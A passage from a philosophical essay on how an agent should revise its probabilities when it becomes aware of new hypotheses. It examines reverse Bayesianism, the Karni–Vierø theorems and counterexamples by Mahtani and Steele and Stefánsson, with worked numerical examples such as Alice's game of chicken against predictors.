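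The refinement view places C inside "some other type", but the limit applies only if Alice also keeps the 0.05. On the normative reading, she can decide that 0.05 was too low, but her reason should not depend on what she has seen since time 0. For instance, she may have based the 0.05 on the odd drivers she had met, without allowing for those who had crashed and stopped playing.

Any catch-all that remains can also affect her choice. When Steele and Stefánsson add one to their table for renting or buying, they can only fill in the outcomes with question marks. Alice is better off, because even an unknown type of predictor must either dare or swerve. Suppose her hindsight prior gives N 0.88, C 0.08 and "some other type" 0.04. If the unknown types always dare, her expected utilities are:

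U(dd) = −10 · (0.08 + 0.04) = −1.2

U(ds) = −1

She should swerve when dared. If the unknown types always swerve, they cost her nothing under either policy:

U(dd) = −10 · 0.08 = −0.8

U(ds) = −0.88 − 0.08 = −0.96

Now she should dare. C is below the threshold of 1/10 in both cases, and her decision turns on predictors she can't yet describe.

### Old sentences with new boundaries

The typical error in redrawing the space is to keep an old probability for a sentence that now covers more possibilities, or fewer, than it did. Catch-alls are the obvious example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* mention a newly discovered disease that becomes an explicit hypothesis about the cause of a patient's symptoms. "Some disease we don't know of" included that disease before the discovery and excludes it afterwards. Alice makes this error if she keeps 0.95 for N and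 0.05 for "some other type", then adds 0.04 for C, so that her probabilities add up to 1.04. If she takes the 0.04 out of the catch-all, "some other type" should fall to 0.01.

Negation can hide the error. Suppose Alice originally considered two types, N at 0.9 and a timid predictor who always swerves at 0.1. "Not timid" also had probability 0.9, since N was the only other type. Then she thinks of C, so "not timid" now covers both N and C. If she keeps 0.9 for N and 0.9 for "not timid", C gets 0. Her probabilities still add up to 1, even though she has ruled out C without judging how likely it was.

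Romanovskiy writes old propositions in capitals and new ones in lower case to avoid this kind of confusion. If Alice does the same, she can see that she assigned 0.9 to NOT TIMID, which corresponds only to n in the new space. The probability of "not timid" also depends on the probability of c, which she hasn't yet decided.

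## Keeping the old probability ratios

After matching her old hypotheses to propositions in the new space, Alice has to decide how much of her old prior to keep. Some of the old probabilities must fall to give the new hypothesis any probability, but the ratios between them can stay the same. If Alice thought one type of predictor nine times as likely as another, she could still think so after conceiving of a third type. The rule of keeping these ratios takes its name from *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010), and several philosophers have defended versions of it.

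### The rule and its arithmetic

Let P be the agent's probabilities before its awareness grows and P+ its probabilities afterwards. For any two incompatible old hypotheses A and B, both with positive probability, the rule is

P+(A) / P+(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose the old hypotheses H1, H2 and so on are incompatible and their probabilities add up to 1. If all the ratios between them stay the same, every old probability must change by the same factor k, so that P+(Hi) = k · P(Hi). The old hypotheses then have a total probability of k. If the new hypothesis receives a share d, they have 1 − d between them, so k = 1 − d and

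P+(Hi) = (1 − d) · P(Hi)

Conversely, multiplying every old probability by 1 − d preserves the ratios, because the factor cancels. With three old hypotheses at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the results for two values of d are:

| Hypothesis | Old probability | New probability, d = 0.1 | New probability, d = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| H2 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| H3 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
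| New hypothesis | (none) | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The probabilities of the old hypotheses stay in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2 throughout. If the agent instead made room for d = 0.1 by subtracting a third of it from the probability of each old hypothesis, H1 would go from 2.5 to 2.8 times as likely as H3, although the agent had learned nothing about either.

If the agent later rules out the new hypothesis, conditioning divides 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18 by 0.9, which brings back 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The rule gets its name because adding a hypothesis this way is the reverse of eliminating it by Bayesian conditioning.

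A refinement adds no possibilities from outside the old list, so d is 0 and each old hypothesis keeps its total probability. If H1 splits into two versions, their probabilities must add up to 0.5, but the rule doesn't determine how to divide that 0.5 between them.

The factor 1 − d applies only when there is no catch-all from which the new hypothesis can take its probability. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) describes someone drawing balls from an urn who gives red a probability of 1/2, blue 1/4 and the catch-all "some new colour" 1/4. After drawing a green ball, she can leave red and blue unchanged and divide the last 1/4 between green and the colours still unknown. She could also lower red to 0.4 and blue to 0.2, which keeps their ratio at 2 to 1.

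If the rule also applied to negations, the new hypothesis would get zero probability, as happened when Alice kept 0.9 for both N and "not timid". Steele and Stefánsson avoid this by limiting their version to basic propositions. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, credits this objection to the philosopher Anna Mahtani and accepts it. He responds with the device that Romanovskiy also took from Roussos, in which the agent chooses one counterpart for each old proposition before applying the rule. The old "not H1" then becomes "H2 or H3".

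### States built from acts and consequences

The economists Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about how people choose. Their model begins with finite sets of acts and consequences. A state is a function that assigns one consequence to each act, so knowing the state would resolve all of the agent's uncertainty.

A later paper, *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø 2020), gives the example of an injured athlete who can take a painkiller or abstain. As far as he knows, he will be ready to compete either next month or not until next year.

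| State | If he takes the drug | If he abstains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Next month | Next month |
| 2 | Next month | Next year |
| 3 | Next year | Next month |
| 4 | Next year | Next year |

If each of two acts has two possible consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. If it occurs to him that he might never compete again, each act has three possible consequences, and there are 3² = 9 states. The five additional states are those in which at least one act ends his career.

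If he instead discovers a new act, surgery, and the consequences are still "next month" and "next year", each of the original four states splits in two according to what surgery would lead to, giving 2³ = 8 states. New acts therefore refine the state space, whereas new consequences expand it. Karni and Vierø's historical examples include Columbus, who could not have listed "finding a new continent" among the consequences of sailing west, and Fermi's first nuclear reactor, a new way to obtain electricity and explosions, which were already familiar.

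An agent doesn't have to regard every state as possible. The athlete is sure that he can't be ready next month without the drug, so he gives states 1 and 3 a probability of 0, and he thinks states 2 and 4 are equally likely. Karni and Vierø treat a state as having probability 0 if the agent's choices show that it is indifferent to what it would receive in that state.

### From preferences to ratios

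The model has five standard axioms that hold at each level of awareness. An agent that satisfies them chooses as if it maximised expected utility, with a probability for each state and a utility for each consequence. Further axioms link its preferences before a discovery to its preferences after it.

One of these is invariant risk preferences, which requires that discovering new acts or consequences not change how the agent ranks lotteries with known odds over consequences it already knew about. If the athlete preferred a sure return next year to some lottery between returning next month and next year, he must still prefer it after thinking of a third possibility.

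Awareness consistency is the main condition that preserves the old probability ratios. It says that if two bets on the old states are extended so that they pay the same as each other in every new state, the agent must rank the extended bets as it ranked the originals.

The ratios follow from this. Suppose P(A) = 0.5 and P(B) = 0.3. One bet pays 3 units of utility if A is true and nothing otherwise, and another pays 5 units if B is true and nothing otherwise. Each is worth 1.5, so the agent is indifferent. After a discovery, let both bets pay nothing in the new states. By awareness consistency the agent must still be indifferent, which requires

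3 · P+(A) = 5 · P+(B)

so P+(A)/P+(B) = 5/3, the old ratio. This assumes that a unit of utility is worth the same before and after, which is where invariant risk preferences come in. In their proof, Karni and Vierø reach the equivalent result that each state's old probability is its new one divided by the total new probability of the old states. That total is 1 − d.

They prove three theorems, each showing that an agent satisfies the axioms if and only if it maximises expected utility and keeps the ratios. The first covers new consequences. The second covers new acts, using a similar axiom about bets on the groups of states into which the old ones have split. The third covers links between acts and consequences that the agent could conceive of but thought impossible. For example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not knowing that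 the water gave mosquitoes somewhere to breed and so helped to spread yellow fever. When an agent discovers such a link, a state's probability rises from 0 to a positive value, which conditioning can never bring about, and the probabilities of the other states shrink in proportion.

Later work simplified the axioms. Karni and colleagues report that Dominiak and Tserenjigmid showed in 2018 that invariant risk preferences follow from the other axioms. Schipper reports that he and a co-author tested this axiom on its own in 2017 and could not reject it, though their subjects discovered only extra outcomes in some lotteries. This result supports the rule only weakly. Because the axiom follows from the others, its failure would have counted against at least one of them, but someone could have stable attitudes to risk and still change the ratios.

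The theorems don't show that an agent should keep the ratios. Anyone who thinks a discovery can rightly make A more likely relative to B will reject awareness consistency.

### What the theorems leave open

Karni and Vierø state that their theory doesn't predict the probability of the new events. They think ordinary Bayesianism has the same limitation, since it doesn't tell an agent what prior to start with. Economists in the tradition of Leonard Savage infer a prior from an agent's preferences, and they could infer d the same way from its preferences after the discovery. This is a fair reply if the aim is to describe an agent that already has those preferences, but it doesn't help an agent that is trying to work out what d should be.

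The rule also places no constraint on the relative probabilities of the new states when there are several, as with the athlete's five. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum determine these with an assumption they call act independence, which is roughly that what one act would lead to is statistically independent of what another would lead to. Suppose the athlete gives a 0.1 chance that the drug would end his career and, independently, a 0.2 chance that abstaining would. The old states then have a total probability of 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72, d is 0.28, and all nine probabilities follow from the old prior and these two numbers, which he still has to supply himself.

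Chambers and Hayashi (2018), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, found that because of this freedom, the model permits arbitrary reversals of preference among the feasible acts when new consequences appear. This holds even if an outside observer can work out exactly how the agent ranks the consequences.

The athlete shows how this can happen. Let competing next month be worth 1 to him and next year 0. At first the drug is worth 0.5 and abstaining is worth 0, so he takes the drug. Now he conceives of a state in which the drug ends his career and abstaining has him ready next year. If that outcome is worth −10, the drug is worth

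(1 − d)/2 − 10d

This comes to 0.29 if d = 0.02, so he still takes the drug, but to −0.55 if d = 0.1, so he abstains. Even an observer who knew that d was 0.02 couldn't predict his choice from his ranking of the outcomes alone. If the end of his career were worth −100 instead of −10, it would still be his worst outcome, but the drug would be worth −1.51 at d = 0.02, and he would abstain. States 2 and 4 stay equally likely in all of these cases.

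Awareness consistency doesn't prevent the reversal because it applies only to bets that pay the same in the new states. Taking the drug and abstaining have the same outcome in only one of the five new states, the one in which both end his career. Schipper thinks Chambers and Hayashi's criticism applies to the way Karni and Vierø construct states, not to the ratio rule itself. That may be so, but the old ratios still don't determine the decision, since an agent can obey the rule and prefer either act.

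### Discoveries that eliminate old states

In their original paper, Karni and Vierø assumed that a state the agent thought possible would remain possible after the agent discovered a new consequence. Karni and colleagues drop this assumption to allow for cases like the Michelson–Morley experiment, which found no sign of the Earth's motion through the aether, the substance that physicists thought filled space. That result led to new theories and discredited some possibilities that physicists had taken seriously.

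In the revised version, the agent keeps the ratios only between states it considers possible both before and after the discovery. Suppose a discovery adds a new hypothesis with d = 0.1 to the three at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and eliminates the one at 0.2. The other two share the remaining 0.9 in the ratio 5 : 3, which gives them 0.5625 and 0.3375. In the athlete's case, he learns that the drug is highly addictive, so taking it will keep him out next month and may end his career. State 2 becomes impossible and only state 4 remains from his old list, so he has no ratio to keep.

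Karni and colleagues justify this by arguing that evidence can falsify a hypothesis but can only support, not prove, a true one. A discovery may therefore eliminate a state, but should not otherwise change the states' relative probabilities. This works if the states are detailed enough to record the evidence, but the athlete's states aren't. If he heard that a teammate had recovered slowly on the same drug, state 4 would become more likely relative to state 2, though both would still be possible.

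They also admit that it is partly a matter of interpretation which states a discovery eliminates. Some people took modern genetics to refute the Lamarckian idea that organisms pass on acquired characteristics, but Lysenko revived the idea in the Soviet Union long after genetics was established.

An agent could do the same revision in two steps, first adding the new states and then eliminating old ones by conditioning. Karni and colleagues point out that the final probabilities can be identical, but that the order matters if the agent has to make a decision before the second step. An athlete who has thought of addiction but hasn't yet concluded that it rules out next month may still take the drug.

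Constructing a hindsight prior requires separating awareness growth from learning evidence. The athlete's awareness grows when he conceives that the drug might be addictive, and he gains evidence when he finds out that it is. If he had no such evidence at time 0, state 2 should keep a positive probability in his hindsight prior, however sure he is now that it is false.

### Bradley's defence of the rule

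Philosophers of science arrived at the rule through the "problem of new theories", which Clark Glymour raised in 1980. The problem is how scientists should revise their probabilities when someone proposes a theory that nobody had considered. Bradley (2017), in *Changing Your Mind*, treats awareness growth as one of several changes of mind that classical Bayesian models can't represent, because in those models an agent already has an opinion about everything.

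Bradley's later defence uses the example of a horse race. You think there are two runners, Speedy and Steady, and have worked hard to estimate their chances. At the last minute you hear of a third horse, about which you know nothing. He applies three principles: your new awareness state should include the possibility that the third horse wins, your new probabilities should be consistent, and you should not revise an opinion unless what you have learned gives you reason to.

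Many sets of probabilities satisfy the first two principles. If you gave Speedy a probability of 0.6 and Steady 0.4, and you now give the third horse 0.25, you could leave Speedy at 0.6 and cut Steady to 0.15. Bradley's third principle, conservatism, excludes this. You have no information suggesting that the newcomer is a greater threat to Steady than to Speedy, so you should multiply both probabilities by 0.75 to get 0.45 and 0.30. He makes an exception where the size of the field affects how the horses run, because then you have also learned something about Speedy and Steady.

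The argument depends on the claim that merely becoming aware of a possibility does not change the balance of reasons between the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson accept the rule for restricted cases, such as sets of mutually inconsistent scientific theories, but give counterexamples to it as a general requirement. Bradley grants that thinking of a new possibility can set off inferences that change the old ratios. He treats those inferences as a separate step, "downstream" of the initial response, which protects the rule but limits it to that initial response.

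Mahtani has suggested that no such rule is needed because, if believing something to a certain degree just means being disposed to bet on it at certain odds, people already have credences in propositions they have never thought about. Bradley replies with the example of a man who has never heard of quetzals but would accept an even bet on any claim about an unfamiliar thing whose name begins with "q". He would therefore bet at even odds that quetzals can fly, but that gives him no reason to adopt a credence of 1/2 in that claim when he finds out what they are. A similar reply would apply to any proposal to determine d from the bets an agent would have taken at time 0.

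Schipper doubts the rule for a different reason. An agent bases its old ratios on a list of possibilities that has turned out to be incomplete, so it isn't obvious why it should keep trusting them. He finds the rule more plausible for ordinary discoveries than for transformative ones that overturn a person's outlook. He also shows that a small doubt about its prior can make an agent appear to violate the rule. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in a prior that gives p a probability of 1/2 and 10% confident in one that gives it 2/3, and always uses the prior it trusts most. It then learns to distinguish finer possibilities. The first prior now has ten refined versions, which all preserve its ratio and each get 9% of the agent's confidence. The second has only one refined version, which gets the full 10%. The agent switches to that one, and its probability for p rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

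This result comes from the agent always using the prior it trusts most. If it instead averaged the priors, weighted by its confidence in each, p would have a probability of 0.9 · 1/2 + 0.1 · 2/3, or about 0.517, both before and after the refinement. The more general doubt about trusting the old ratios doesn't depend on that method of choosing a prior.

### Applying the rule at time 0

Suppose Alice is an open-minded updateless agent whose old prior, P, gave 0.9 to the normal predictor N and 0.1 to the timid one who always swerves. She has since heard something that makes N ninety-nine times as likely as the timid type. Her hindsight prior, P+, still keeps the 9:1 ratio, because it excludes evidence from after time 0.

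If "should have assigned" is read normatively, she should keep the 9 : 1 ratio only if she still endorses it. If the ratio came from her old contempt for the predictor's home town, Bradley's conservatism doesn't require her to keep it, since she has a reason to revise it. The inferences he places downstream also belong in the hindsight prior, as long as they rest only on what she knew at time 0. If conceiving of the crazy predictor C shows her that she had misread those facts, she should correct the ratio before calculating anything.

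If the ratio survives, her hindsight prior gives N a probability of 0.9(1 − d), the timid type 0.1(1 − d), and C a probability of d. Against the timid type she loses nothing under either policy, because he swerves and she dares. So

U(dd) = −10d

U(ds) = −0.9(1 − d) − d = −0.9 − 0.1d

and she should swerve when dared if d is above 1/11, or about 0.09. Had her old prior made N and the timid type equally likely, the same calculation would put the threshold at 1/19, or about 0.05. A plan to swerve when dared is less costly if fewer of the predictors are of the type that takes advantage of it. With d = 0.07, then, an Alice whose old ratio was 9 : 1 dares and one whose old ratio was 1 : 1 swerves.

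## When the old ratios should change

Alice could reasonably keep the ratio between normal and timid predictors when she thought of a crazy one. In other cases, keeping every old ratio would force an agent to give a plausible new hypothesis a probability of 0, or to keep a comparison it can now see is mistaken. Several philosophers have tried to limit the rule to avoid these results.

### A second tenant and a second engraving

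*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) describes a guest in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. The guest hears someone singing in the shower and thinks it is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob. Bob is the only tenant the guest knows of, so the guest also gives "a tenant is singing" a probability of 1/2. It then occurs to the guest that there might be a second tenant.

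"Bob" and "a tenant" had the same probability before the discovery, so the rule requires them to stay equal. But now

P+(a tenant) = P+(Bob) + P+(the other tenant)

and the first two can be equal only if the other tenant gets 0.

Applying the rule only to incompatible propositions doesn't help. "The landlord" and "a tenant" are incompatible and cover every case the guest can think of, so keeping their ratio leaves each at 1/2. "The landlord" and "Bob" are also incompatible, so keeping their ratio leaves Bob at 1/2 too, and again no probability is left for the other tenant. The natural response is to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely and let "a tenant" become more likely.

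Mahtani pairs this with a case about a fair ten pence coin. You think that the tails side always shows a lion, so heads, tails and lion each have a probability of 1/2. Then you find out that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. The engraving makes no difference to how the coin lands, so heads and tails should stay at 1/2, and Stonehenge should take its probability from the lion. If the new possibility gets 0.2 in each case, the results are:

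| Shower | Before | After | Coin | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 | Lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The other tenant | (none) | 0.2 | Stonehenge | (none) | 0.2 |
| A tenant | 0.5 | 0.6 | Tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two cases start with the same probabilities and have the same logical structure. A rule that uses only old probabilities and logical relations must therefore give the same result in both cases, and that result will be wrong in one of them. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule will fix this.

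Mahtani thinks the missing information lies in attitudes the agent already had to things it had not consciously considered. If the guest had never visited before and the flat looked like communal accommodation, the guest would be mildly surprised to learn that another tenant was singing. A close friend who had often stayed in the flat and had never heard of anyone else living there would be astonished. Mahtani argues that the two guests must have had different attitudes to the possibility all along, though she leaves open whether those attitudes were credences and makes no claim about radically new concepts.

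An agent constructing a hindsight prior doesn't have to settle that question. The two guests knew different things about the flat before they thought of another tenant, and both can use that knowledge now. Likewise, someone who knows the coin is fair has a reason to keep heads and tails equally likely, and that reason doesn't depend on any hidden opinion about Stonehenge.

### When one hypothesis turns out to be two

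Jan's friend, who gave 1/3 to each of three political positions and then 1/4 to each of four, also breaks the rule. When he learned that there were two kinds of liberal, "liberal" went from as likely as "conservative" to twice as likely. If he had instead added "leftist" as a fourth position and given each 1/4, all the old ratios would have stayed the same. Equal division conflicts with the rule when a discovery splits some hypotheses into more parts than others, but not when it adds a hypothesis that the old ones didn't cover.

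One could object that the two kinds of liberal are subcategories, and that the friend should divide his probability among the main categories first. A zoologist wouldn't rank one species of big cat alongside a whole genus. Pettigrew replies that political categories don't form a fixed hierarchy. Getting one's position recognised as a main category can be a shrewd political move, so you can't infer much from a position's level about how many people hold it.

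This example will persuade only those who think equal division was a reasonable way to start. If the friend had taken his three figures from a survey, discovering a distinction among liberals would give him no reason to think there were more of them. Mahtani's coin is a more serious problem for the rule, because almost everyone agrees about the probability of heads.

### Discoveries that connect things the agent already knew

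Steele and Stefánsson give another kind of counterexample, in which the new possibility is relevant to a comparison between old ones. In one, a man sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair rather than being just warm friends. Then someone points out that they could be planning a surprise party for his birthday, and he becomes less sure.

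Some invented numbers show how the ratio changes. Suppose he had thought friendship nine times as likely as an affair, and that a secret visit had a probability of 0.5 given an affair but only 0.01 given friendship. After the visit, the odds on an affair were

(0.1 · 0.5) : (0.9 · 0.01) = 0.05 : 0.009

or about 5.6 to 1. He now thinks that if they are friends, there is a 0.1 chance that they are planning a party, in which case a secret visit would also have a probability of 0.5. This raises the probability of a visit given friendship to

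0.1 · 0.5 + 0.9 · 0.01 = 0.059

and the odds on an affair fall to 0.05 : 0.0531, slightly worse than even.

The ratio he should use in his hindsight prior depends on where he puts time 0. If time 0 comes before the visit, he can keep friendship nine times as probable as an affair, since the thought of a party gives him no reason to change that ratio. If time 0 comes after the visit, the visit is part of his evidence, and he has to replace 5.6 to 1 with 0.94 to 1.

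The cinema example works similarly, although it is a refinement. A filmgoer thinks a thriller and a comedy equally likely. She then realises that the French or German might be easy or hard to follow. She considers the cinema's owner simple-minded, so she expects easy language, and she associates easy language with thrillers. Say that she gives easy language a probability of 0.9, and that she thinks two-thirds of the easy films and a quarter of the hard ones are thrillers. Then

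P+(thriller) = 0.9 · 2/3 + 0.1 · 1/4 = 0.625

and a thriller is now 5/3 times as likely as a comedy.

A defender of the rule might say that she should have expected a thriller all along and has only corrected sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she couldn't have made the inference earlier because, although she knew about the owner and about thrillers, she hadn't considered that language could make a film easy or hard. An open-minded updateless agent would use 0.625 whichever description is right, because that is what the probability should have been, given what she knew.

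Steele and Stefánsson's example from physics is less clear. Nineteenth-century physicists could compare the claim that everyone would measure the same speed of light, however fast they were moving, with the claim that the measured speed would depend on their motion. Steele and Stefánsson say that becoming aware of special relativity, and later accepting it, changed physicists' relative confidence in these claims. But accepting a theory takes more than conceiving of it. A physicist whose time 0 was in 1850 could give the first claim more credit because there turned out to be a coherent theory behind it, but should leave out the experiments that later supported that theory.

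### Where an old ratio comes from

These cases involve two different causes. To separate them, let Q be the agent's ur-prior, and let E be the evidence it had at time 0. For two old hypotheses A and B, Bayes' theorem gives

P(A) / P(B) = [Q(A) / Q(B)] · [Q(E | A) / Q(E | B)]

The first factor compares how probable A and B are before any evidence, and the second compares how well they predict what the agent knew. A new hypothesis that is incompatible with both does not appear in the formula, which is why the rule works so often. The ratio changes only if thinking of the new hypothesis leads the agent to revise one of the two factors.

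The surprise party changes the second factor because it makes the visit much less strange if the two are friends. The difficulty of the language also changes the second factor, because it gives the filmgoer's opinion of the owner some bearing on the genre.

In the example of Jan's politics, the first factor changes. The friend set his probabilities by dividing 1 equally among the positions on his list. With four positions on the list, the same method gives liberals 2/4 and conservatives 1/4. Pettigrew explains the singer in the shower the same way. If the guest had known of three possible singers from the beginning, they would have given each a probability of 1/3, making a tenant twice as likely as the landlord.

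The coin also involves the first factor, but counting possibilities gives the wrong answer. The fairness of the toss supported the original numbers, and it is a reason to treat heads and tails alike. The lion had a probability of 1/2 only because it seemed to be the only way tails could come up.

### Restricting the rule

One could restrict the rule to the agent's most specific old hypotheses, provided that they exclude one another. This is close to Karni and Vierø's original version, in which the rule covers complete states. It handles the singer in the shower, since "the landlord" and "Bob" are specific and "a tenant" is broader. But it gets the coin wrong. Heads and lion were the most specific outcomes on the old list, so they would have to stay equal, and if Stonehenge got 0.2, a fair coin would have a 0.4 chance of landing heads. It also fails in the cinema example, because if "French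 thriller", "French comedy", "German thriller" and "German comedy" keep their ratios, thrillers can't become more likely relative to comedies.

In a draft that Mahtani discusses, Steele and Stefánsson proposed keeping the ratio between A and B only if the awareness growth is evidentially irrelevant to them. They counted it as irrelevant in either of two situations:

- A and B are both incompatible with everything new.
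- Assuming that something new is true leaves the ratio between A and B as it was.

This lets the guest raise the probability of "a tenant" relative to the landlord, because the new possibility is compatible with the first but not the second. But heads and lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so the definition treats Stonehenge as irrelevant to them and requires their probabilities to stay equal. The condition also wrongly allows the probability of tails to rise. Evidential irrelevance is a sensible idea, but this definition depends on logical relations, which are the same in the shower example.

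Steele and Stefánsson's published article considers a weaker principle called Awareness Rigidity. The agent finds the smallest set of new possibilities that corresponds to everything it could previously conceive of. Call the proposition that covers this set T*. The principle says that, for any old proposition A,

P+(A | T*) = P(A)

An agent that assumed its old list was complete should get its old probabilities back. If the filmgoer discovers that the film might be a drama, T* is "thriller or comedy", and the two must still be equally likely given that the film isn't a drama.

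In a refinement, T* covers everything and has probability 1. The formula becomes P+(A) = P(A), so every old proposition has to keep its exact probability. The filmgoer would have to leave "thriller" at 0.5 after thinking of easy and hard language. Steele and Stefánsson reject the principle for this reason. They don't decide whether an agent could rationally violate it in an expansion, but Mahtani's coin example suggests that it could. If adding Stonehenge counts as expanding a list that contains heads and lion, T* is "heads or lion". The principle then makes those two equally likely given T*, so heads again falls below 1/2.

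One can also defend the rule by saying that the old sentences express different propositions after a discovery, so there is no old ratio to preserve. Steele and Stefánsson call this ad hoc, and Mahtani adds that a rule about old propositions would have no content if every discovery replaced them with new ones.

### Matching the propositions first

A more limited version of this idea helps. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides awareness growth into two stages. In awareness revision, the agent works out its new set of possibilities and decides which new propositions correspond to its old ones. In belief extension, it assigns probabilities to the result. Roussos argues that Mahtani's cases raise a problem about the first stage, and that a version of reverse Bayesianism that takes this correspondence as an input can handle them.

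Before the discovery, "Bob" and "a tenant" referred to the same possibility on the guest's list. The guest can match that possibility to "Bob" in the new space, which preserves the ratio between Bob and the landlord. Someone tossing the coin can instead match the old possibility "tails, showing a lion" to "tails", so that the ratio between heads and tails stays the same.

Roussos's model doesn't determine which match to make. He proposes that agents choose conservatively, keeping whatever earlier reasoning about the structure of their possibilities still holds after the discovery. For the coin, that could mean keeping the division into two sides, which never depended on the engravings.

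Matching can't explain every change of ratio. The filmgoer has no difficulty matching her old "thriller" to "easy thriller or hard thriller", but the probability of a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.625 because of what she knows about the owner.

### Awareness growth followed by learning

A defender of the rule could instead split the filmgoer's change of mind into two steps. First, her awareness grows and all the old ratios stay the same. Then she revises some of her probabilities by Jeffrey conditionalisation, as she would after ordinary learning. This form of conditioning applies when a proposition becomes more likely without becoming certain. Bradley similarly distinguishes an agent's initial response from its later inferences.

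With the same figures for thrillers among easy and hard films, the filmgoer can keep "thriller" at 0.5 in the first stage only if she gives easy language a probability of 0.6:

0.6 · 2/3 + 0.4 · 1/4 = 0.5

In the second stage, she raises her probability for easy language from 0.6 to 0.9, and her probability for "thriller" rises to 0.625. But nothing she knew ever supported 0.6, because she believed all along that the owner was simple-minded. She also learns nothing between the two stages. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second stage is a strange, spontaneous kind of learning that would be hard to justify, and that the only reason to add it is to save the rule.

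The two-stage account does even worse on the original version of the shower example. If the first stage keeps the probabilities of "Bob" and "a tenant" equal, it gives the other tenant a probability of 0, and Mahtani points out that conditioning cannot raise it afterwards.

An updateless agent gains little from the division into stages, because it judges policies by the finished hindsight prior and never acts on the first-stage probabilities.

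### An agent that doubts its own prior

Schipper gives an example in which an agent switches to a less trusted prior, and presents it as a possible generalisation of reverse Bayesianism. The agent follows the rule at two levels. Each refined prior keeps the old ratios, and the refined versions of a prior together receive the same confidence the agent had in the original. Even if the agent has very little doubt about its most trusted prior, it can still appear to break the rule if that prior splits into enough versions.

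(Schipper's figures for the less trusted prior contain a slip. He splits its probability of 2/3 into 2/4 and 1/4, which add up to 3/4. An earlier illustration in the same note uses 3/6 and 1/6, and the example works with those figures.)

Schipper adapts the method from a model by the economist Ortoleva, in which an agent abandons its prior after an event that the prior made extremely unlikely. In Schipper's version, a new idea can lead the agent to abandon its prior even without new data. But which prior the agent then adopts depends on how many refined versions of each it distinguishes, and that has nothing to do with whether the discovery is relevant to the old comparison. If the less trusted prior had split into as many versions as the other, the agent would have kept its original ratio after the same discovery.

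An agent who doubts a ratio should look for a reason in the discovery to favour one prior over another. The man who thought of a surprise party had such a reason, because he could see that he had underestimated how often friends might meet in secret.

### Checking the ratios pair by pair

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that awareness growth can affect any of an agent's credences, so the agent need not hold any general part of its old prior fixed. They still think the ratios between propositions should stay the same when the discovery is irrelevant to those propositions. Romanovskiy is more optimistic about finding a systematic method. He argues that reverse Bayesianism has exceptions but can still be part of a general procedure for revising credences.

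A workable procedure for the hindsight prior is to ask, for each pair of old hypotheses, whether having the new one on the list would have affected their comparison at time 0. The agent can proceed as follows:

1. Write down why it gave the two hypotheses the ratio it did. The reason might be evidence, a rule such as equal division, or a fact such as the fairness of a coin.
2. Add the new hypothesis to the list, without adding any evidence from after time 0.
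3. Go through the same reasons again. If they still support the old ratio, keep it. Otherwise, replace it with the ratio they support now.

This is not a formal rule, so it can treat Mahtani's two cases differently. The guest had treated the landlord and Bob alike, as two people who might be singing, and learning of a third person gives no reason to favour either of them. The guest should therefore keep the ratio between the landlord and Bob, but not the one between the landlord and "a tenant". In the coin case, the original numbers were based on the toss being fair, so the agent should keep the ratio between heads and tails.

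The answers for different pairs have to be consistent. If A was twice as likely as B and B was three times as likely as C, an agent that keeps both ratios must also keep A six times as likely as C. If it has a good reason to change the ratio of A to C, it was wrong to keep at least one of the other two.

Suppose Alice got her 9:1 ratio of normal to timid predictors from reports she had read before time 0 about ten drivers in the predictor's home town. Nine of the drivers had dared at least once. She counted all nine as normal because a timid driver never dares and she knew of no other type. If those nine had always swerved against opponents who were certain to dare, thinking of a crazy predictor gives her no reason to reclassify them, and the ratio stays at 9:1.

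But suppose that three of the nine had dared against opponents like that and crashed, and that she had blamed their brakes. Craziness would explain the crashes better. If she now counts all three as crazy, there are six normal drivers for each timid one, and the ratio in her hindsight prior should be 6:1. She reinterpreted the reports only after seeing the predictor dare, but that doesn't matter as long as the reports themselves support the new reading.

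With the new ratio and a share d for the crazy predictor, her expected utilities are

U(dd) = −10d

U(ds) = −(6/7)(1 − d) − d

She should swerve when dared if d is above 2/23 (about 0.087) instead of 1/11 (about 0.091). The change in the ratio barely affects her decision. The three crashes matter much more as evidence about d itself.

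## Choosing the weight of the new hypothesis

Once Alice has settled the ratios between her old hypotheses, she still has to choose d, the probability she gives the new one. If N was the only type on her old list, d is p(C). Several rules would give her a value for d, but the values differ, and most of the rules need an input that she may find as hard to supply as d itself.

### Why the weight cannot stay at zero

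Pettigrew's bets on Jan's politics show what is wrong with leaving the credence in the new hypothesis at 0. An agent with credence p in a proposition will pay £pS for a bet that returns £S if the proposition is true, so Jan's friend would pay £1 for each of his three bets that return £3. With no credence in "leftist", he can lose £3 but can't make a profit.

Pettigrew credits the argument to a 1955 paper by Shimony and considers it slightly less compelling than the usual betting argument, in which the agent loses money however things turn out. Even if the friend will probably break even, he now accepts that Jan could be a leftist, so he is risking £3 with no chance of a gain.

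The same fault can affect a policy. Suppose someone offers Alice a free seat belt that would halve the harm of a crash. If p(C) is 0, the policy of always daring has an expected utility of 0 with or without the belt, so she has no reason to put it on, even if a crash had a utility of minus a million.

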